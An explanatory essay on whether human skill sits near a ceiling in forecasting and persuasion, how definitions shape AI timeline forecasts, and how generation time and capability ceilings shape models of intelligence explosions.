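Chess is too large for anyone to have solved, but it is probably also a draw with perfect play. All 12 regular games in the 2018 world championship match were draws. The best engines draw so often from the normal starting position that tournament organisers make them start from positions that favour one side.

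Chess engines have shown that the champions don't play almost perfectly. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a 2026 post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, uses handicaps to measure the gap between engines and people. When computers first overtook the world champion, people could win again if the computer started one pawn down. Today the best engines can give up the equivalent of about 2.4 pawns. Two players who are equally far from perfect can still draw most of their games, so a high draw rate shows that a ceiling exists but not how near the players are to it.

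### "Near that limit": Narayanan and Kapoor's two predictions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people are already close to the best possible performance in many important kinds of work. They think there are few real tasks in which AI could outperform people by as much as it has in chess. In other tasks, they expect a high "irreducible error", meaning mistakes that nobody can avoid because events are partly random.

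Forecasters' scores show what they mean. A common measure, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If an event has a true chance *p* and someone forecasts *f*, then on average:

score = *p* × (1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. On the Brier score, which measures forecasting error, someone who says 60% gets 0.22 on average, and a perfect forecaster, who says 70%, gets 0.21. No skill can remove that 0.21 given the same information, but a forecaster who can find out more may be able to reduce it. An election that looks like a coin toss in May may be almost certain to someone who has read the parties' private polls.

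Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. *AI is not normal technology*, a critic's reply, describes these predictions as already false or about to be. Both have since had serious tests.

### AI against champion debaters

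*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader. In most of the experiments, members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated it again. Some of the human persuaders had won an earlier persuasion tournament. Others were elite debaters, including four world champions. These debaters chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

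| Persuader | Average change in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of the persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and length | about 9.7 |
| AI with no such limits | 13 to 14 |

The coached debaters still lost, even though they had practised against the AI that beat them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate result for each human persuader in the first two experiments, and none of the 318 estimates was above the AI's average.

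But the AI tied with the coached debaters only when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did. Normally it replied in under a second with nearly 300 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted very well how far people changed their minds, whether or not the claims were true.

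This counts against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning. They accept that machines are faster but think speed is irrelevant in most areas. In these conversations, speed seems to have been the AI's whole advantage. But the tie at human speed gives them some support, because it suggests that the AI had more arguments than the debaters but not much better ones.

The donation experiment comes closer to their prediction. People talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for Save the Children, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than people who had talked about something unrelated, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence more.

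Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticised a similar test, in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity. They pointed out that people often give to charity willingly, so a donation isn't clearly against their self-interest. This objection applies more strongly to £1. So the experiments refute the idea that skilled people are near the limit of persuasion in general, at least by text, but they don't show that AI could talk someone into something dangerous or ruinous.

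Most of the effect also wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about the policies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision about giving. What people already believe and what they hear elsewhere may limit any persuader who talks to them only once.

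### AI against the best forecasters

AI has caught up with the best human forecasters but has not clearly passed them. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the AI team's score in each contest, where 0 is a tie and a negative score means the people won.

| Contest | AI team's score against the professionals |
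|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is far too small to distinguish from chance, and four of the ten professionals still individually beat every AI system. That same summer, an AI won a season of the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest that anyone can enter, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported in July that Metaculus forecasters had given this a 15% chance. One win over about fifty questions involves a lot of luck, but Robert de Neufville, a skilled forecaster who had doubted AI systems a year earlier, now thinks they are close to the best human forecasters. He mentions in *Tetlock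 Among the Machines* (2026) that he works with an AI forecasting company.

ForecastBench, another running comparison, has produced similar results. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from people working mostly alone, although teams do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges that its human baseline is old and plans a new round. The Metaculus contest is better evidence because the people and the machines answer the same questions at the same time.

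Good Judgment also suspects that some AI systems copy the prices on prediction markets, where people bet on events. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked this part of ForecastBench and found that none of its 527 forecasters reliably beat the market price they had been shown. An AI system and the superforecasters' median came closest. If the best people and the best machines both do no better than about the market price, there could be a real limit on how accurate these forecasts can be. Or the price may already reflect the work of many good forecasters, and neither people nor machines have yet found much to add.

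So far, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held, but the most relevant part of their prediction about persuasion is untested. They don't seem to have replied directly to the 2026 results. In a September 2025 guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, they argued that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't overcome them just by improving its own design. Chaos and slow experiments would still be limits of this kind even if both predictions failed.

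The next year or two should show whether AI levels off near the ability of the best people or keeps improving. One reason to expect it to level off is that a 2010 study by Daniel Reeves and others found prediction markets only 3% to 6% more accurate than simple statistical models for American football games and film revenues. But according to Astral Codex Ten, sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues deliberately keep teams evenly matched. On questions about world events, professional forecasters already improve on naive guesses by about three times as much as the markets did in sport.

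Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best people at about 70%. He makes three rough guesses at the highest possible skill by supposing that the remaining improvement is as large as some past one, such as the gap between chess champions and engines. If a market run by excellent forecasters gives a 50% chance to an event that will in fact happen, the best possible forecaster would on average give it 54%, 56% or 62%, depending on the guess. Even the smallest of these advantages would be worth a fortune to someone who bets on thousands of questions, but someone with a single decision to make would often still be surprised.

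## How do definitions and limits change forecasts of advanced AI?

Two people can agree on what AI will be able to do each year and still give different dates for "human-level AI" because they define it differently. Forecasters also disagree about how fast AI will improve once it does much of the research that improves it. The height of any limit on ability mostly affects how capable AI eventually becomes, and has much less effect on how soon it gets there.

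### Every task or every job

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). Some estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation.

| | Every task | Every occupation |
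|---|---|---|
| Researchers who answered | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |

In both versions, the researchers were told to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. The 50% dates are still 69 years apart. This is odd, because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

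Grace and colleagues don't know why researchers gave later dates for automating all occupations than for automating all tasks. Before the question about all occupations, researchers had to estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, and then think of a job that would be among the last. Picturing one job that is hard to automate probably makes full automation seem further away. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

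Even the form of the question affected the forecasts. Some researchers were asked for the year in which the chance of machines doing every task would reach 50%, and their answers averaged 17 years away. Others were asked for the chance in fixed years, and their answers implied that it would reach 50% in 34 years.

Superintelligence could also arrive years after human-level AI, so the two need separate forecasts. Asked to suppose that machines could already do every task, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years, and a 60% chance within thirty.

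### Two forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives more recent dates. In April and May, the institute asked its panel for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists. It then asked when this would happen, if it did. To count as AGI, a system must meet all of these conditions:

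- It is commercially available.
- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance.
- It can do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. If agreement came, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

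The 2050 date therefore applies only if the milestone comes this century. An expert with these median views would give a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The overall chance would reach 50% around 2057, assuming a straight line between the experts' 50% date of 2050 and their 75% date of 2065.

The panelists were also forecasting a vote. Someone who expects a qualifying system in 2035, but thinks the panel will argue about it for years, should give a later date. *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey* makes a related criticism of an earlier question, which, unlike the AGI question, didn't ask for a probability. It asked what percentage of panelists in 2030 would choose the label "rapid" for AI progress, and someone who expects 30% of them to choose it isn't giving a 30% chance that progress will be rapid.

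In November, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published their own forecasts rather than surveying others. They assumed that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI down. All six think the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028. They describe TED-AI in one place as able to automate all white-collar work, and in another as better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The second description is more demanding, since most white-collar work doesn't require a top expert.

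The Superhuman AI Researcher has to replace the researchers at one kind of company. It need not be on sale or skilled in other fields, such as tax law, so it could arrive in 2027 even if AGI comes much later. But TED-AI requires at least as much skill as the institute's AGI, and the two groups' forecasts are still far apart. The institute's median expert gave about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25). Definitions explain some of the difference between the groups, but most of it must come from different views about the pace of progress.

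The panel also answered before METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was the biggest single reason for the AI Futures Project's change. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how strong it is.

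Lifland and colleagues took METR's estimate to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. They then kept only the runs of their model that matched the estimate, and got a median date of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. A model that gave such a low probability to the effect estimated for November is a shaky basis for predicting the following year, and the group couldn't firmly establish what had gone wrong.

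The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after the group published its model. The institute's panel may also have underestimated the pace of progress. Its experts and superforecasters expected that by the end of 2026, the best AI would complete software tasks of about three and a half hours 80% of the time. METR measured just over three hours for Anthropic's Mythos while the survey was still open.

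### Why doubling progress takes ten times the labour

A doubling of progress implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers' own work. Cotra (2026) works through the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

AI companies improve their models by using more computing power and by finding more efficient algorithms. "Effective compute" is the amount of computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra estimates that they have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, but widens the range to 2 to 3 times because nobody knows how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

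Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computers for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal importance:

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computers, making progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the higher speed, so Cotra guesses that it now takes about ten times the labour. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is close to Cotra's figure, though self-reports can be too high.

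### Three kinds of growth

The argument about pace is mostly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build better AI still. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in ability driven by this process. Economists and AI forecasters often model it with one equation, which Ord examines in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

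Here *A* is the AI's ability on some chosen measure, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast that ability grows. The constant *k* sets the pace, and *r* determines how strongly current ability speeds up progress. Suppose *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 1 per year.

| Value of *r* | After 6 months | After 0.9 years | After 0.99 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ (slower than exponential) | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.24 | 12 |
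| 1 (exponential) | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 | 148 |
| 2 (hyperbolic) | 2 | 10 | 100 | No value: *A* reaches infinity after 1 year |

With *r* at 1, every doubling takes the same time. With *r* at 2, the first doubling takes six months, the second three months and the third six weeks, so infinitely many doublings fit into one year. Mathematicians call the point where *A* becomes infinite a singularity. Any *r* above 1 eventually produces one.

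Ord derives *r* for a simple case from a standard economic model of research. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed set of computers, and *A* is its efficiency, so doubling *A* gives the company twice as many AI researchers. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the work they get done by 2^λ, where λ is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's efforts. Another number, β, says how quickly ideas become harder to find as *A* rises. Then:

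*r* = 1 + λ − β

If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, *r* is 1.2 and growth is explosive. If β is 0.9 instead, *r* is 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential. An explosion can therefore happen even if ideas get harder to find, as long as the research workforce grows fast enough to compensate. Ord notes that this model describes an explosion of AI labour, because each AI researcher stays as intelligent as before. More intelligent researchers could make progress even faster.

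Other assumptions give much slower growth. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) starts from Bostrom's model, in which the speed of improvement is the effort put into a system divided by how hard the system is to improve. If both rise in proportion to the system's intelligence, their ratio stays the same and intelligence grows at a constant rate, as if *r* were 0. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) describes a system that improves forever, but each gain is half the previous one. If its intelligence starts at 1, it gains ½, then ¼, then ⅛, and never reaches 2.

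### What a ceiling does to the curve

Real growth runs into limits. The usual way to model this is to subtract a term that starts small and grows faster than the rest. For exponential growth with a ceiling at *K*:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA* − *kA*²/*K*

When *A* is 1% of *K*, the second term slows growth by 1%. When *A* is half of *K*, it slows growth by half, and at *K* growth stops. Ability therefore follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off. With a ceiling of 1,000 and *k* at 1 per year, ability that starts at 1 reaches 52 after four years, compared with 55 without a ceiling. Someone measuring progress in the fourth year could hardly tell the two curves apart, but after ten years ability is 957 with the ceiling and about 22,000 without it.

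Faster-than-exponential growth can level off in the same way. Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) therefore distinguishes an intelligence explosion (a rapid rise far beyond the human level) from an intelligence singularity (infinite intelligence in finite time). A finite ceiling rules out the singularity, but an explosion is still possible if the ceiling is far enough above the human level.

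Ord lists six kinds of ceiling that could end an explosion.

| What sets the ceiling | Why progress would stop there |
|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments and can't predict every chaotic system |
| Available resources | Our solar system has only one star, and expanding to others is slow |
| The type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than physics allows |
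| The type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may use its computers far less well than some other design |
| Training data | Some skills leave few records, especially skills that people can't put into words |
| The first AI in the chain | A flaw in the starting system may stall the process early |

An intelligence explosion could stop well below the first of these, although writers often assume that it would end only there and so picture its product as perfectly rational. Two explosions could also end at different levels, for example if one laboratory started with a better type of algorithm than another.

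### Generation time

The equations above treat improvement as continuous, but developers release new AI systems in steps. Ord calls the time for one round of improvement the "generation time" and shows that it determines whether ability could approach infinity.

Suppose each round takes a year. By any given date, the AI has completed a finite number of rounds, and each has added a finite amount, so its ability is still finite, however large the gains are. The same is true if rounds get shorter but always take at least some minimum time, such as a week.

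A singularity requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described how this might happen in 1985. If AI does the research that doubles computer speeds, each doubling also makes the AI researchers twice as fast. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Ord proves that ability reaches infinity in a finite time only if the lengths of the rounds of improvement add up to a finite total and ability would grow without bound over endless rounds. If the rounds take 1 year, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their total length grows without limit, although each round is shorter than the last. A huge gain in each round can't make up for rounds that shorten too slowly.

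Growth can therefore be faster than exponential without leading to a singularity. Suppose an AI improves by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third, and so on. After a year it is about 310 times as capable, compared with about three times if it had kept improving by 10% a month. But its ability is finite on every future date. Ord argues that this kind of growth is much more likely than a singularity, because rounds of improvement almost certainly can't become arbitrarily short. Rewriting the software around a model may take seconds, but training a better model takes months, and inventing a new way to make chips can take decades.

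He suggests that an explosion would go through these phases:

1. At first, people do all the research and ability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and rounds get shorter, so growth becomes faster than exponential.
3. Rounds reach their minimum length. If each one still multiplies ability by the same factor, growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate.
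4. Ability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

### Ten doublings or twenty

A worked example shows how much the ceiling and the generation time each matter. Suppose ability starts at 1 and doubles every round until it reaches a ceiling of either 1,000 or 1,000,000. The first round takes twelve months, and each later round takes half as long as the one before, with a minimum of one month.

| Round | Length in months | Months since the start | Ability |
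|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 18 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 21 | 8 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 22.5 | 16 |
| 5 | 1 | 23.5 | 32 |
| 7 | 1 | 25.5 | 128 |
| 10 | 1 | 28.5 | 1,000 (the lower ceiling) |
| 20 | 1 | 38.5 | 1,000,000 (the higher ceiling) |

The higher ceiling makes the final ability a thousand times as great but delays the end by only ten months. Once rounds have reached their minimum length:

extra time ≈ log₂(higher ceiling ÷ lower ceiling) × shortest round

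Raising the minimum length of a round has a larger effect. With no minimum, ability would reach both ceilings just before month 24, about 17 hours apart. If no round can take less than three months, ability doesn't reach even the lower ceiling until month 42. If every round took twelve months, ability would take ten years to reach the lower ceiling and twenty to reach the higher one, so the height of a ceiling has little effect on dates only if progress speeds up.

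Suppose also that an AI counts as a superintelligence once its ability reaches 100. It passes that level in the seventh round under either ceiling, so a ceiling of 1,000,000 doesn't make superintelligence arrive any sooner. With a ceiling of 50, the AI would never reach it. If growth slowed gradually near the ceiling instead of stopping abruptly, the last few doublings would take longer, and the AI would reach a milestone close to the ceiling noticeably later.

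### How far could software go?

If AI took over AI research, the quickest gains would probably come from software, because nobody has to build a factory to use a better algorithm. Genewein and colleagues estimate how fast effective compute has been growing from three yearly factors. Hardware has given about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year, companies have spent about 2.5 times as much, and algorithms have become about three times as efficient:

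1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to a factor of ten a year, and warn that all three figures are uncertain.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated how much AI progress software alone could add. They start from the moment when AI can do all AI research and assume that the number of chips stays fixed. They guessed that software could improve by very roughly 6 to 16 factors of ten before reaching its limits. They gave about a 60% chance that an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten years into one.

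At a factor of ten a year, progress would multiply effective compute by 1,000 in three years and by ten billion in ten. These figures are guesses that depend on other guesses, especially about how quickly ideas become harder to find. But if they are even roughly right, software has room for a very large jump, and whether the jump happens within a year depends more on the returns to research than on how far software can ultimately improve.

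More effective compute doesn't guarantee equal progress in every skill. Ord points out that much recent progress came from training models on tasks whose answers a computer can check. On tasks without such a check, a model might stop improving however much computing power it had. An explosion in efficiency could then reach its limit without producing a system better than people at everything.

### Thorstad's objections

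*Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, makes the best-known case against an intelligence explosion. In Harris's summary of the hypothesis, an AI that improves itself becomes better at improving itself, and after many rounds it could be much smarter than the average human. Thorstad argues that this requires fast growth to last for a long time, a strong claim that needs much better evidence than its supporters have given. He also raises more specific objections.

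**Ideas get harder to find.** In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Improvements to AI may also get harder to find, which would slow progress, but each one adds to the AI workforce, as the equation for *r* shows. Progress speeds up if the workforce's output grows faster than the difficulty, and slows down if it doesn't. Rising difficulty means that β is above zero, which is widely accepted, but it prevents an explosion only if β is at least as large as λ.

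**Some steps can't be sped up.** Even if AI made all the thinking instant, researchers would still have to wait for experiments. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports, as one of METR's main conclusions, that nobody at Anthropic has yet observed a bottleneck, or strongly diminishing returns, that would prevent further acceleration. This evidence is relevant, but it comes from progress at twice the old speed, and a shortage of computers for experiments might become serious only at ten or fifty times. Cotra's figures also give Thorstad some support, because they imply that ten times the labour has produced only twice the progress.

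**Hardware has physical limits.** Transistors can't shrink forever, and chip factories need a lot of money and energy. This is a good objection to forecasts of endless hardware growth, but a weaker one to forecasts of a few years of rapid software progress, because new software can run on existing chips.

**More computing power may bring only modest gains in intelligence.** Computers have become exponentially faster, but chess programs have gained rating points at a roughly steady rate. The EA Forum's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper explains that he uses this to argue that the gains in intelligence from better hardware have been shrinking. He is responding to Bostrom, who inferred from the growth of computing power that AI gets easier to improve as it becomes more powerful. Thorstad seems right that faster chips are not the same as more intelligence. But a steady rise in chess ratings is also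 an exponential rise in playing strength, so whether chess shows diminishing returns depends on the measure used.

Tom Davidson and a co-author replied to the philosophical critics in a paper announced as *rebooting the singularity*, arguing that people should take the singularity hypothesis more seriously than they recently have. The talk *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a position in between, arguing that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but that it is credible that self-improvement could change AI enough to affect safety within a short time.

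Thorstad's objections seem strong against growth that continues through dozens of doublings, but much weaker against a few years of very fast growth. Ord points out that even without an intelligence explosion, AI that sped up research by a constant factor of ten would produce a decade of progress every year.

### Bottlenecks and what might offset them

Genewein and colleagues also expect growth to follow an S-curve eventually. They discuss several things that might slow it and what could offset each one.

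| Possible bottleneck | What might offset it |
|---|---|
| Developers run out of high-quality data | Models learn from data they generate themselves, in simulations or in the real world |
| Companies can't keep raising their spending by 2.5 times a year | Better chips and algorithms still make a given piece of AI work about four times cheaper each year |
| Each equal gain in ability takes ten times as much effective compute | Effective compute grows about tenfold a year, so ability still rises steadily |
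| Some tasks still require people | Companies have more reason to automate those tasks, because they hold up everything else |
| More advanced models need far more computing power to run | Today's abilities become cheap anyway |

The last two rows are less helpful than the others, because a reason to automate a task doesn't make automation possible, and cheap access to today's abilities doesn't produce better ones. The cost reduction is still impressive. If work gets four times cheaper every year, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today will cost about $250,000 in six years.

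The third row matters most for forecasts. Exponential growth in computing gives only steady progress if every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same amount of ability, but exponential progress if ability rises in proportion to effective compute. Genewein and colleagues think the truth could be anywhere between the two. They also doubt that a single average forecast is much use for making decisions, since small differences in a growth rate soon produce enormous differences in the result. They think AI progress could continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, but that the current approach could also reach its natural limits by then.

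### Which unknowns change the date?

In the worked example, the first three rounds take 21 of the 28.5 months needed to reach the lower ceiling but raise ability only to 8. The date therefore depends mostly on the early rounds. It changes greatly with how much AI speeds up research today, how long the next model takes to train and how quickly rounds get shorter, and researchers can at least partly measure all three. Ord suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their generation times.

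A deliberate slowdown would also change the date. A six-month pause before any round delays everything that follows by six months. But it slows the pace of progress far more in the late rounds because they are shorter. The pause makes a one-year round 50% longer and a one-month round seven times as long.

The upper limit on intelligence and the number of chips and stars that a superintelligence could eventually use mainly affect the end state. Nobody has data about the late rounds of improvement. Ord shows that no measurement over a limited period can establish whether growth will become explosive, because later gains may be above or below the current trend.

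A low ceiling could prevent a milestone altogether. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will level off below TED-AI should include a 20% chance of "never" in the forecast, as well as a date for the other 80%. The limit may also apply to only some skills. Programming and mathematics give fast, reliable feedback, but Epoch's experiment showed that AI still does poorly at inventing new training methods. A lack of feedback in fields such as management or diplomacy might hardly delay the Automated Coder but could delay a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense by decades.

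Forecasters therefore need to say which milestone they mean, even when they agree about the pace. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. If Patel means a system that slightly outperforms the best human in most subjects, he could be right even if AI levels off soon afterwards. But AI would have to improve well beyond that level to outperform an entire research field in a tenth of the time.
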